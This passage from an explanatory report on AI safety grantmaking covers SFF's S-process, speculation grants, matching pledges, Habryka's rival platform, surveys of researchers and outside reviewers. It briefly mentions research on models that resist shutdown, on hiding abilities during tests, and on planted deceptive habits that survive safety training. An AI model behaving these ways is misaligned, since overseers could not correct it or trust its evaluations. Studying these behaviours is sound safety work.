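### Early grants, tracks and matching pledges

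A round takes six to eight months, so SFF lets speculators, who are chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, approve smaller sums quickly. Most organizations receive the money within a month of approval, and SFF subtracts it from whatever the panel later recommends. If the panel recommends less than the speculators awarded, the organization keeps the full award. This happened to the Secure AI Project in 2025, when speculators awarded $520,000 and the panel later recommended $383,000. Such excesses totaled $0.59 million across the round.

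These Speculation Grants also control entry to the round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), over 95% of the applications its panels evaluated in past rounds had received one. Recommenders may add an application without one, but rarely do. In practice, most applicants therefore need two champions, a speculator to get them into the round and a recommender to fund their work. SFF refills speculators' budgets when a later round settles their grants. This gives speculators some reason to back what they expect the panel to like, which may differ from what they think is best.

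SFF added the freedom track in 2024, along with the fairness track, which focuses on people AI might leave behind. Recommenders on every track can fund any eligible application, so the track labels don't reliably show where the money goes. In 2025 the freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million, but applications aimed at freedom alone received $1.11 million from the whole panel.

Budgets within a panel can differ widely. In 2021 the recommender who directed the most money had about twice as much as the one who directed the least. In 2025 the three freedom recommenders directed an average of $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million on the main track and $0.6 million on the fairness track. Both Tallinn's opinion of the recommenders and how much each of them found worth funding affect these figures. SFF had expected the freedom track to direct only $2 million to $4 million.

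Some recommendations are matching pledges, which SFF introduced in 2025. The applicant picks a deadline for raising money from other donors and a rate, from 25 cents to $4 of Tallinn's money for each dollar they give. At a rate of $2 per dollar, a group must raise $50,000 from other donors to collect a $100,000 pledge. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations. MIRI had to raise $1.392 million by the end of that year to collect most of its award.

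The software raised the evaluations of applicants who accepted pledges, because each pledge was supposed to bring in outside money. Some of SFF's totals include this bonus, which matters to a donor who treats them as ratings. Habryka's own platform has no such adjustment, so evaluators decide for themselves whether a match makes a grant more valuable.

### How much money the process moves

Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) have grown quickly but unevenly. The totals below come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its report on the 2025 round.

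| Year | General rounds | Total distributed or expected |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1 | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | 2 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | 2 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | 2 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | 2 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | 1 | $19.86 million |
| 2025 | 1 | $34.92 million |

The 2023 figure includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a faster spinoff that Habryka's team started. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* describes the same basic method, in which evaluators estimate a project's value at several funding levels and funders review the evaluators' reasoning. The 2024 figure leaves out a separate $4.1 million round for computer chips with built-in safeguards.

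The 2024 and 2025 totals were both well above SFF's estimates of $5 million to $15 million and $10 million to $20 million, respectively. Tallinn may have liked the simulation's results and given more, as the process is meant to allow, or SFF may estimate cautiously. For 2026, SFF planned $10 million to $20 million for the main track and $2 million to $4 million for each of the other two. It scheduled those recommendations for September and the results of three smaller rounds on other causes for the end of November.

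### What a recommender saw from inside

Mowshowitz's complaints in 2021 began with the curves. Suppose two equally good groups each have a first-dollar value of 10, which falls in a straight line to zero at the amount the group says it could use. If a recommender can do 5 units of good per dollar elsewhere, they stop funding each group when its line drops to 5. A group that says it could use $200,000 gets $100,000, while one that says it could use $1 million gets $500,000 because it asked for more.

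Recommenders can correct for this by bending the curve or doubting the applicant's figure, but Mowshowitz thought they did not correct nearly enough. He advised applicants to ask for a lot of money and have a believable plan for spending it. He also worried that groups would then feel obliged to spend what they got and would grow faster than they could manage. He mentioned a planned update that would let recommenders enter any falling curve, making it easier to distinguish what a group could spend from what it could spend well.

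The 2021 round also had so much money that every recommender on his panel would have returned a substantial part of the budget if given control of all of it. An applicant didn't need an enthusiast, because it was usually enough for one recommender to think the grant was better than doing nothing. By 2026 money was short, and Mowshowitz would happily have seen his choices receive far more than the round contained. Enthusiasm matters more when money is short, so the 2026 round should be a better test of the idea.

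Recommenders have less time for each application than they used to. Even in 2021, Mowshowitz thought that some six- and seven-figure grants were made after remarkably little investigation. Usually only one person looked into an applicant, for a few hours at most, and some applicants got no investigation at all. He wanted paid assistants to do preliminary research. In 2026 the panel faced more than 200 applications, and SFF expected each recommender to spend about 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application before any meetings. Mowshowitz regularly worked longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt that the process was "clearly breaking down". AI tools helped, and he thought better software could save much more time.

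SFF requires recommenders to skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, but not to evaluate each one fully. Recommenders can therefore specialize somewhat, and a panel of twelve can evaluate more applications in depth than one person could. But a promising project can still go unfunded if the one recommender who would have championed it only skimmed it.

### Habryka's criticism and the replies

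Habryka is proud of the S-process but thinks SFF's managers have made it too cautious. He told Chen that they adopted a rule permanently barring applicants for anything resembling advocacy of violence, even a joke told by a fictional character. They also stopped Speculation Grants to advocacy organizations during the 2026 round. By his account, this affected about 25 groups that had been told to expect money and delayed between $3 million and $10 million. If he is right, a champion can fund an unpopular project only when the organizers find it acceptable.

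Chen, who has applied to SFF, called its application the most complicated he had ever seen. Habryka also objected that recommenders had to look at every application, including ones far outside their expertise. *SFF is very suboptimal*, an essay by a recommender in the 2026 round, calls the process slow and unpleasant for everyone involved. The recommender still thought the grants probably did more than half as much good as a better system could do with the same budget.

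In July 2026 Habryka opened a rival platform. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) promises a round every three months and a short application, and lets evaluators ignore fields they don't know. No participant can block another's grant. When two people want to fund the same group, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one wants it to have $100,000 and the other $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000. A recommender can still save money by hiding an interest in a project, so the rule divides costs fairly only if recommenders are honest about what they want to fund.

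People familiar with SFF's rounds corrected parts of the announcement in the comments. One pointed out that recommenders can bring in applicants who have no Speculation Grant, and that SFF asks recommenders only to skim the applications. Habryka had also written that SFF made recommenders use a fixed rubric. A commenter replied that this was probably a checklist in an optional AI tool for improving their notes. Habryka removed the claim about the rubric and softened the one about Speculation Grants, though he still wouldn't tell applicants that these grants were meaningfully optional.

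Habryka knows the process as well as almost anyone, but he runs a competitor that charges a fee, and his organization received a $1.3 million recommendation from SFF in 2025. Mowshowitz, who will be an evaluator on the new platform, agreed with another critic's specific complaints about SFF but still judged the fund positively overall.

Evaluators at Lightcone Commons earn 2% of the money they direct, so one who persuades funders to give $5 million through their list could earn $100,000. The fee should attract capable people and reward those who explain themselves well. But it may also reward evaluators who make weak projects sound exciting, and discourage them from advising funders to save money for later.

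### When the most optimistic rater decides

Any system that lets enthusiasts decide will fund some projects because somebody overrated them. Suppose six recommenders consider two projects whose true values are 7 and 5. The better project is easy to judge, and all six rate it at 7. The other is hard to judge, so their ratings scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of 2. If their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will rate the worse project above 7. With twelve recommenders, the chance rises to 87%. The average of six ratings for the worse project would be above 7 less than 1% of the time.

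A panel like this tends to fund projects that are hard to judge, whether or not they are good. Its defenders can reply that the average rating is reliable only if the raters' errors are random. If the lone enthusiast understands something the others don't, averaging gives little weight to the panel's best information.

The S-process limits the damage an optimistic recommender can do, because they can waste only their own budget and Tallinn can shrink it. But he then has to judge the recommenders, much as Open Philanthropy had to judge its advisers. Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust an evaluator should spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching debates. That might be enough to notice careless reasoning, but an intelligent person who argues well for a mistaken view would be much harder to catch.

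Harmful projects are a more serious problem. If one recommender loves a project and eleven think it will make AI more dangerous, the algorithm treats those eleven much as if they found it dull. Philosophers call the general danger the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to act. Mowshowitz proposed letting recommenders enter negative values that everyone could see, but he found no formula for using them that didn't encourage manipulation.

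SFF lets recommenders publicly disown a grant and marks such grants with asterisks. In 2025, at least two recommenders disowned a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio, but the recommendation stood. Even the Synthetic Mean Recommender had contributed $108,000 to it, because a few high values can also outweigh many zeros in an average.

In the S-process, recommenders restrain one another mainly through persuasion. In 2021, several organizations that some recommenders had planned to fund got nothing after other recommenders argued that the organizations would do harm. Those who gave way may well have been right to do so, but the more readily recommenders defer to their colleagues' doubts, the more the S-process resembles a committee.

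## The case for surveying the whole field

With either advisers or a panel, the funder has to decide whom to trust. Advocates of surveys would rather ask everyone who knows the field, so that no single respondent matters much. Suppose Kestrel Lab deserves 6 out of 10, and each expert's score differs from that by a random error with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent, the average of $n$ scores has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1 for four experts and less than 0.3 for fifty. The funder can get close to the correct score without knowing which of the fifty are good judges.

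Surveys also take little time per respondent. Daniel Dewey spent 100 hours studying MIRI, which is as long as 400 people would spend in total on a fifteen-minute questionnaire. A clique that could win over two of a funder's four advisers would find it much harder to shift the average of 400 answers. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but it leaves any mistake that most respondents share, including one they copied from each other.

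Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wanted to fund better measurements of what language models can do in the real world, but expected this to speed up AI development somewhat. To guard against the unilateralist's curse, in 2023 she surveyed 47 people with years of full-time work on AI risk about whether the plan would do more good than harm. She tried to cover the main schools of thought and sent everyone a one-page account of the risks and benefits. According to *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, 30 people replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea.

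Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the plan, 25 of the 47 would still have favoured it. One commenter wanted an independent party to run such surveys, objecting that Cotra had chosen the respondents herself, that the survey wasn't anonymous, and that she had a lot of influence over funding in the field. An independent survey would have been better, since people who may need a grant have a reason to be polite about a grantmaker's plan. Still, Cotra asked about one proposal that everyone could read, whereas most surveys ask people to compare dozens of research areas, with a sentence or two about each.

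### Which agendas researchers favour

In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company with its own alignment research, posted a questionnaire on two online forums and offered to donate $40 for each eligible respondent. About 125 alignment researchers rated how promising they found each type of research, on a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising", and later predicted how the whole community would answer.

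According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents were most excited about interpretability and about evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Practical ways of correcting models, such as removing deception, came next. They were less excited about getting AI to solve alignment, and least excited about theoretical work, including designs with provable safety.

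They also predicted this order accurately, which weakens the case for the survey a little. If researchers already know what their colleagues think of each agenda, a funder could learn the average by asking a handful of them. But they were wrong about each other on other questions. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most tasks, within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly thought most colleagues saw alignment research and progress in AI capabilities as incompatible. A survey is most useful on questions like these, where a well-connected adviser could sincerely misreport what the field believes.

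Respondents generally doubted that alignment research was on track to succeed before AGI arrives, or that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Their enthusiasm for interpretability was therefore for the best of a set of agendas they considered inadequate. AE Studio concluded that funders should back more neglected approaches. It acknowledged that it pursues such approaches itself, and that most of them would belong to the unpopular category of theory. A donor could reasonably cite the same answers as a reason to fund interpretability or to fund something that wasn't on the list.

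The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to get more precise judgements. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage.
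- **Tractability:** another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. Work on forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Tests of whether models help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons came second, followed by tests for deception. Traditional machine learning theory ranked near the bottom.

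Only 53 people answered, and they rated about five areas each. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5, the highest rating. If a fourth person had given it a 3, its score would have dropped to 19.13 and it would have tied for fourth place. Four of the top five areas had just three or four ratings per question, and the researchers left out another 29 areas because too few people had rated them. The result for the sixth-ranked area, finding abilities that models hide during tests, is more dependable because 16 people rated it.

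The $10 million budget also affected the ranking. Respondents rated access control, which helps keep intruders away from powerful models, 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. A funder with $100 million and ten years might rank it much higher.

McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, reached a similar result by interviewing 17 experts, who were most excited about interpretability, evaluations and governance research. AE Studio recruited through forums, O'Brien and colleagues mostly approached people who had written relevant papers, and McLean chose interviewees partly for variety. Evaluations did well in all three studies, so their popularity probably doesn't depend on one unusual sample.

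In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, an event run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), instead asked attendees which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports the answers of 59 attendees, who could each name up to three. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy led the list. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of fourteen.

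Researchers may have changed their minds since 2024, but not necessarily. Someone can think technical research is the most promising work and also that it already has the most money and people. O'Brien and colleagues also left policy off their list, so nobody could rank it first.

The summit's organizers also asked whether people working on existential risk should direct more or less effort to various dangers "on the current margin". On a scale from −2 to +2, attendees averaged +0.78 for the danger of people using AI to seize power and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. One critic suspected that some attendees had imagined a growing budget and voted for more of everything, while others had imagined a fixed one and felt obliged to cut something. If so, the averages mix answers to two different questions. Attendees were also split on misaligned AI, with those who expected AGI by 2032 leaning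 towards more work on it and the rest leaning towards less.

### Putting a price on a researcher

Scott Alexander avoided the word "promising" by asking for exchange rates. He invited readers of his blog with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to value various goods in units of one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS. A respondent might say that one new AI journalist was worth two new researchers. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports 61 responses, of which he kept 50. Most of those he discarded came from people who had failed a comprehension question.

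One of the goods was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer implied that each researcher was worth $125,000, but estimates varied widely and Alexander gave reasons to distrust the figure. Commenters quoted medians that made a technical AI academic worth five typical researchers and a typical AI journalist worth slightly more than one.

The value of policy caused the most argument. Respondents' medians equated a five-percentage-point improvement in US AI policy with about $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or with 13 technical academics. One commenter found this wildly implausible, because the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies and has a budget of about $6 trillion. Another partly defended it, because the best AI think tanks were asking for $2 million to $5 million each and seemed influential, so $8 million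 might buy such an improvement. A third thought "5%" was so vague that any clarification would change the estimates enormously.

Vague questions seriously weaken the argument that errors cancel. If half the respondents imagine a new law and the other half imagine slightly better-informed officials, surveying more people won't bring the median closer to the value of either outcome.

Alexander also tried giving more weight to people with more experience and to those he trusted, and this barely changed the results. That is some evidence in favor of surveys, since a funder who had picked the best judges from this group would have learned much the same thing. We can't tell from this whether a different group would have agreed.

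Even with a precise exchange rate, a donor wouldn't know where to give. A commenter with knowledge of MATS estimated that adding one person to a cohort cost only a quarter or a fifth of Alexander's rounded $100,000, which makes MATS look like a bargain. Another commenter replied that the last person admitted is usually weaker than the average graduate, and that other programmes had already paid for much of that person's preparation.

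### Who is asked and who answers

The organizer of a survey has to decide who belongs to "the whole field", and that decision can affect the result more than the number of answers does. Rob Bensinger asked roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely humanity was to suffer an existential catastrophe because it had done too little technical safety research. He reported 44 responses in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. According to a comment on *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, people who said they worked at MIRI gave an average of 70%, and the others averaged about 19%. At those averages, the overall figure would be 24% if one respondent in ten worked at MIRI and 44% if half did. McLean interviewed nobody from MIRI because nobody there was available, though many interviewees criticized the organization.

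Justen, Base and Li asked 54 experts in 2023 what AI safety most needed, and the 19 who answered put information security experts first. The organizers warn readers to treat the averages as the views of experts "well-known to experienced CEA employees", not of everyone in AI safety.

| Survey | People approached | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's survey | 47 | 30 (64%) |
| Bensinger's survey | about 117 | 44 (about 38%) |
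| Justen and colleagues | 54 | 19 (35%) |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 515 | 53 (about 10%) |
| AE Studio | anyone eligible on two forums | about 125 |
| Alexander's survey | experienced readers of his blog | 61, of whom he kept 50 |
| Summit survey | people attending the summit | 59 who agreed to publication |

A critic of the summit survey thought the organizers had invited people partly for their views, recommended essays to them about AI-enabled seizures of power, and then polled them on whether that danger deserved more attention. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety. An organizer replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays, and that attendees had upvoted some of the essays, but accepted that the effect was real. So a small group can still influence a survey by choosing whom to invite and what to recommend they read.

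Open invitations produce a different bias. A reader who gave up on AE Studio's questionnaire because it was too long expected the people who finished it to be junior and less involved. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for over a year. So most respondents were working in the field, but a year of work on one agenda doesn't qualify someone to compare it with twenty others.

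O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this by asking people to rate only what they knew. Specialists may therefore have rated their own specialities, and nobody can check because the survey was anonymous. Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area 4 or more on both importance and tractability. The researchers took this as a strong sign of good opportunities for funders, which may be right, though people rarely spend their careers on problems they consider unimportant or hopeless.

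### From a promising agenda to a good organization

Kestrel Lab's proofs are the kind of work that AE Studio's respondents liked least. A donor who relied on that survey would pass over the lab without learning that engineers use its software every week. The same donor might give to a badly run evaluation group because evaluations are popular. Opinions about agendas can help a donor decide where to look, but people who rate an agenda usually haven't examined the staff, budget or recent work of every group pursuing it.

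Very few surveys compare organizations by name. AE Studio's survey did so incidentally, by letting participating researchers choose where their $40 went. AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time research projects for newcomers, received 37 of the 93 choices that AE Studio listed, MATS received 26, and FAR AI came third with 11. The researchers were giving away real money, though not their own, and many may have chosen a programme they had attended out of gratitude.

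In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, 38 people who run AI safety organizations told the careers charity how applicants could best improve their skills. The programmes they mentioned more than once included, in order, BlueDot's courses, the Talos Fellowship and MATS. Their opinion is useful because employers see what graduates can do. But they were advising job hunters, and a short course that almost anyone can take may be the best recommendation for most people even if it doesn't produce the best researchers.

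### Asking the people who were helped

Some surveys ask an organization's users whether it helped them. Users know things that outside experts don't, such as whether a course taught them anything or a conference led to a job. Users can answer without having a view on how dangerous AI is.

The most thorough was a 2020 survey by Open Philanthropy of people doing, or interested in, work it considered a priority for the long-term future, including AI safety and biosecurity. It invited 242 people and paid each respondent $200, and 217 responded even though the questionnaire probably took about three hours. Respondents first listed, without prompting, the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. Later they rated how much each item on a list of 34 organizations, writings and discussion groups had helped or hindered them. "Slightly helped" earned one point, "helped" three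 and "helped a lot" ten, with matching negative points for harm.

The two methods gave different results. Local and university groups came first or tied for first when people answered unprompted, but fourth or seventh when they worked from the list. Open Philanthropy came first or second with the list and thirteenth or fifteenth without it. It advised readers to largely ignore its own high scores, since it had run the survey, knew who had said what, and may have received credit for other groups it funded. It also suspected that people who see a name sometimes answer an easier question instead of the one asked, namely whether they like the organization. But a list can also remind people of help they had forgotten.

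Surveying users still required trusted advisers, who recommended most of the people to invite. Some of these advisers worked at organizations on the list. Open Philanthropy also asked its Committee for Effective Altruism Support and other advisers to estimate the value of each respondent's career, and used these estimates to weight the answers. OpenAI did much better with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to receive high weights and to credit their employer.

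A deeper problem with all such surveys is that users can't see what they would have done without the help. Marius Hobbhahn took a master's degree and began a PhD to prepare for AI safety work, won a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, went through MATS, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Perhaps he needed both the grant and MATS, in which case the fund and MATS could each claim full credit for Apollo. Or perhaps he was determined enough to manage without either. Even he can't be sure, since he never saw what would have happened without them.

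The error can be large. Suppose 60 graduates of a programme sincerely say they owe it their careers, but 40 of them would have found another way into the field. Counting their answers would suggest that the programme added 60 people to the field, when it added only 20. The programme could learn more by finding out how many of the applicants it narrowly rejected entered the field anyway.

Those rejected applicants rarely appear in surveys of users. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose calls the 2020 results mainly "data about success stories", because most people who had left the field or been driven away by an organization were not invited.

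Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a member of the team that funds such programmes, reports that 60% of respondents named something the team was funding among their top four influences. Respondents named university groups most often (82 of 329), followed by 80,000 Hours (66). Only six named MATS, but this is weak evidence against it. MATS was then about two years old, and the earlier survey had found that people often took two to four years to become well enough known for advisers to recommend them. The counts also don't account for cost, so a large programme can rank above a small one that does far more good per dollar.

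### Why so few rankings appear in public

Open Philanthropy named only the ten highest scorers on each of its main measures when it published the results of its 2020 survey. It feared that a low score would damage an organization's reputation more than the evidence justified, since the organization might just have been most active in the wrong years for the survey. That fear is reasonable in a small field where most groups depend on grants. A reliable ranking would also need many raters who knew each organization well, and O'Brien and colleagues struggled to find three people for some entire research areas.

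The omission matters because the best of the 34 influences received about 40 times as many points as the worst. Donors reading the public version can't tell whether a missing organization came eleventh or last. Rose invited people who needed the fuller results for their work to ask for them, so professional grantmakers may have learned which groups did badly, while small donors saw only the highest-ranked ones.

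## The case for reviewers from outside the AI safety community

Advisers, panelists and survey respondents mostly come from the AI safety community. Many of its members read the same essays, attend the same events and hope for money from the same few funders. Some critics would rather hear from qualified outsiders, such as professors of machine learning or cryptography, who don't need the community's approval.

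### What outsiders add

A professor with a secure job and no wish for a safety grant has little to lose by calling a celebrated safety paper dull. Outsiders also know things that insiders may not. A safety group that trains its own newcomers and publishes mostly on forums could spend a year reinventing a method that statisticians abandoned long ago, while a reviewer who remembers the earlier work might notice quickly. In 2016, an outsider found gaps in one of MIRI's proofs.

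Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that the safety researchers were slightly less familiar than the others with standard machine learning concepts. At most about ten safety researchers took part, so this is only weak evidence of such a gap in knowledge.

### What outsiders may miss

Insiders reply that good technique isn't enough, because whether a project makes AI safer also depends on which dangers are real. An outsider may reject the danger a project addresses or never have heard of it. Suppose a team wants to test whether a model will resist being switched off. Insiders see the point because they know about instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. A professor who hasn't met this idea may not see why a model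 would resist.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Among the academics, 70% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. If a funder picked three such academics at random, there would be a 34% chance that none of them knew even a little about it. Academics also agreed more than safety researchers that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI, averaging 3.27 compared with 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

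The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety concepts, and Field concludes that explaining the concepts would be a good start. That may be true, but people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. People who know astrology's vocabulary are probably also more likely to believe in it. A funder can't tell from this correlation whether outsiders would change their minds after a week of reading.

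### What machine learning authors think of safety research

The largest recent survey suggests that few AI researchers share the AI safety community's main worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports answers that 4,260 published AI researchers gave in the summer of 2024. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment or control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%.

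The other 97% may still take existential risk seriously. Field cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which roughly 40% of machine learning authors gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. Somebody could hold that view and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize a later survey in the same series for treating researchers as forecasters, and note that the organization behind it focuses on existential risk. Their own question allowed each person only one worry, so it didn't measure how many take the others seriously.

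A more useful question for a funder is whether researchers value safety work at all. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that 69% of respondents thought society should prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. So a typical outsider may well sympathize with safety research but doubt the particular danger a project addresses. All these answers date from early 2025 or before, and AI has changed a great deal since.

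### Dividing the question

Technical quality and relevance are separate questions, so a funder could ask outsiders to score only quality and insiders to score only relevance, much as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI's papers in 2016.

The funder still has to combine the scores, and averaging them works poorly. A project that scores 9 for relevance and 1 for quality, because its main proof is wrong, would average 5, the same as a decent project that scores 5 on both. Multiplying the scores gives 9 for the first project and 25 for the second, which better reflects how little a broken proof is worth. A funder could also set a minimum for each score and reject any project that falls below either minimum.

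This division works well when outsiders can check the work without knowing its purpose. They can say whether a proof is correct or whether someone has already published it. It works badly when reviewers need to know the purpose to judge what counts as a fault. One outside reviewer of a MIRI paper complained that its algorithm would take far too long to run. The reviewer was right about the speed, but Soares replied that MIRI was "not looking for practical algorithms". He counted the method as progress because a computer could eventually finish it, whereas existing theories of ideal reasoning describe calculations that no computer could ever finish.

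Experiments raise the same difficulty. Suppose researchers train a model to hide a dangerous habit, then test whether ordinary safety training removes it. An outsider can check the code and the statistics. But the experiment is only informative if the planted habit resembles deception that might arise on its own, and that depends partly on what future AI systems will be like. An outsider may mark the study down as artificial while an insider praises it because nobody has a natural example to study, and both ratings would mix judgments of quality and relevance.

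Insiders could use this argument to excuse almost any weak method by replying that the critic has missed the point. A funder can limit this by requiring applicants to state in advance what the method has to achieve. The outsider then judges whether the method achieves that goal, and the insider judges whether achieving it would help.

### Two committees, the same papers

Even on technical quality, an outsider's score is of limited use if another outsider would have given a very different one. NeurIPS has twice tested how much reviewers agree, with machine learning researchers judging work in their own field.

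In 2014 the conference's program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 10% of the submissions, chosen at random, to two separate committees. Each committee had its own area chair and its own reviewers, usually at least three per paper. Cortes and Lawrence revisited the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe a larger repeat in 2021, in which the committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the paper.

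| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Split decisions expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | about 51% |

The random figure for 2021 comes from the acceptance rate of 22.7%. Two committees that each accepted that share of papers by lottery would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of them. The real committees disagreed about a third less often.

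Many of the splits were over borderline papers. The share of conflicting decisions falls from 23% to 16% after accounting for the 2021 committees' own notes on which decisions could have gone the other way. But some papers split because one committee found closely related earlier work or an incorrect proof that the other had missed. A funder would hire outsiders to catch these faults, but a single panel of them would not do so reliably.

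The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the 882 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A funder that picked the top 3% of proposals by technical scores alone would be relying heavily on luck.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the scores came from, using a model that splits each one into three parts:

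$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s score for paper $i$, $f_i$ is the part of the score that all reviewers share, $b_j$ is reviewer $j$'s general harshness or generosity, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is that reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of $f_i$, $b_j$ and $\epsilon_{ij}$ were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for harshness, about half the variation in individual scores reflected opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

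Adding reviewers and averaging their scores seems to have helped less than it would have if their private opinions were independent. In that case, the average scores of two three-person committees should have had a correlation of about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55.

The same reviewers agreed even less about importance. In 2014 they also answered yes or no on whether each paper might have a major impact, and the correlation between committees was only 0.27. In 2021 one committee flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, with three in common. Yes-or-no answers and rare flags tend to make agreement look worse, but the pattern supports asking outsiders about quality and leaving importance to somebody else. Cortes and Lawrence similarly recommend that conferences collect separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality and have the committee combine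 them by an agreed rule, so that reviewers don't each decide privately how much each quality counts.

They also found that reviewers were better at recognizing weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Rejected papers with higher scores were later cited slightly more, but accepted papers' scores had no detectable relationship with their citations. Accepted papers probably differ less in quality, which makes any relationship harder to find, and citations don't measure safety. Still, a funder would do better to use outsiders to screen out flawed proposals than to choose the best ones.

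Nobody ran a comparable test with AI safety insiders, who might agree with each other no more often than NeurIPS reviewers did. NeurIPS reviewers also judged finished papers, whereas grant reviewers often have only a plan to judge, which leaves more room for opinion.

### Evaluators near to and far from the subject

An experiment in medical grant review gives better evidence about how a reviewer's distance from a subject affects their ratings. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with a US medical school that was awarding grants for research on hormone-related disease. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers, only some of whom had published on such diseases. Each researcher rated the likely impact of 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, on a scale from 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 ratings. The researchers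 didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was rating them.

The researchers measured distance by comparing each proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own publications. The farthest evaluators scored proposals about one point higher than the nearest, which is a large effect given that scores typically varied by only 1.7 points after allowing for differences between proposals and between evaluators. The far evaluators' scores were higher but no more scattered, probably because they saw fewer of the flaws.

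The experiment couldn't show that the harsher scores were more accurate, since nobody knew the proposals' true worth. But ranking the proposals by the nearest expert's score instead of the average of all the evaluators' scores moved a typical proposal by about 32 places out of 150. Further analysis suggested that the nearest experts were better at telling strong proposals apart. Boudreau and colleagues doubt that averaging the opinions of many distant evaluators can make up for what each one misses.

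An outsider to the AI safety community may be very close to a project's method. A professor who has spent twenty years proving software correct, but has never read about AI risk, is closer to Kestrel Lab's proofs than an insider who works on AI policy. If the medical result carries over, the professor should be the stricter judge of the proofs, and a famous expert on image recognition might be too kind. Funders should choose outsiders for their knowledge of the project's method, and avoid comparing a specialist's score for one proposal directly with a generalist's score for another.

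The experiment provides much less evidence about relevance. All the evaluators were medical researchers, and presumably none of them doubted that hormone-related disease exists, so we can't infer from their ratings how reviewers would treat work on a danger they consider imaginary. The evaluators also didn't see the applicants' names, which removed most of the favouritism that makes some funders want outside reviewers.

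Outsiders may not rate new ideas any higher than insiders do. Proposals that combined subjects in very unusual ways got lower scores, and the most novel fifth received most of the penalty. Evaluators near the subject and those far from it marked these proposals down by similar amounts. The researchers could not rule out that some of the proposals were worse. But if evaluators were misjudging them, replacing insiders with outsiders would not have solved the problem.

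### Who reviews and who decides in recent programmes

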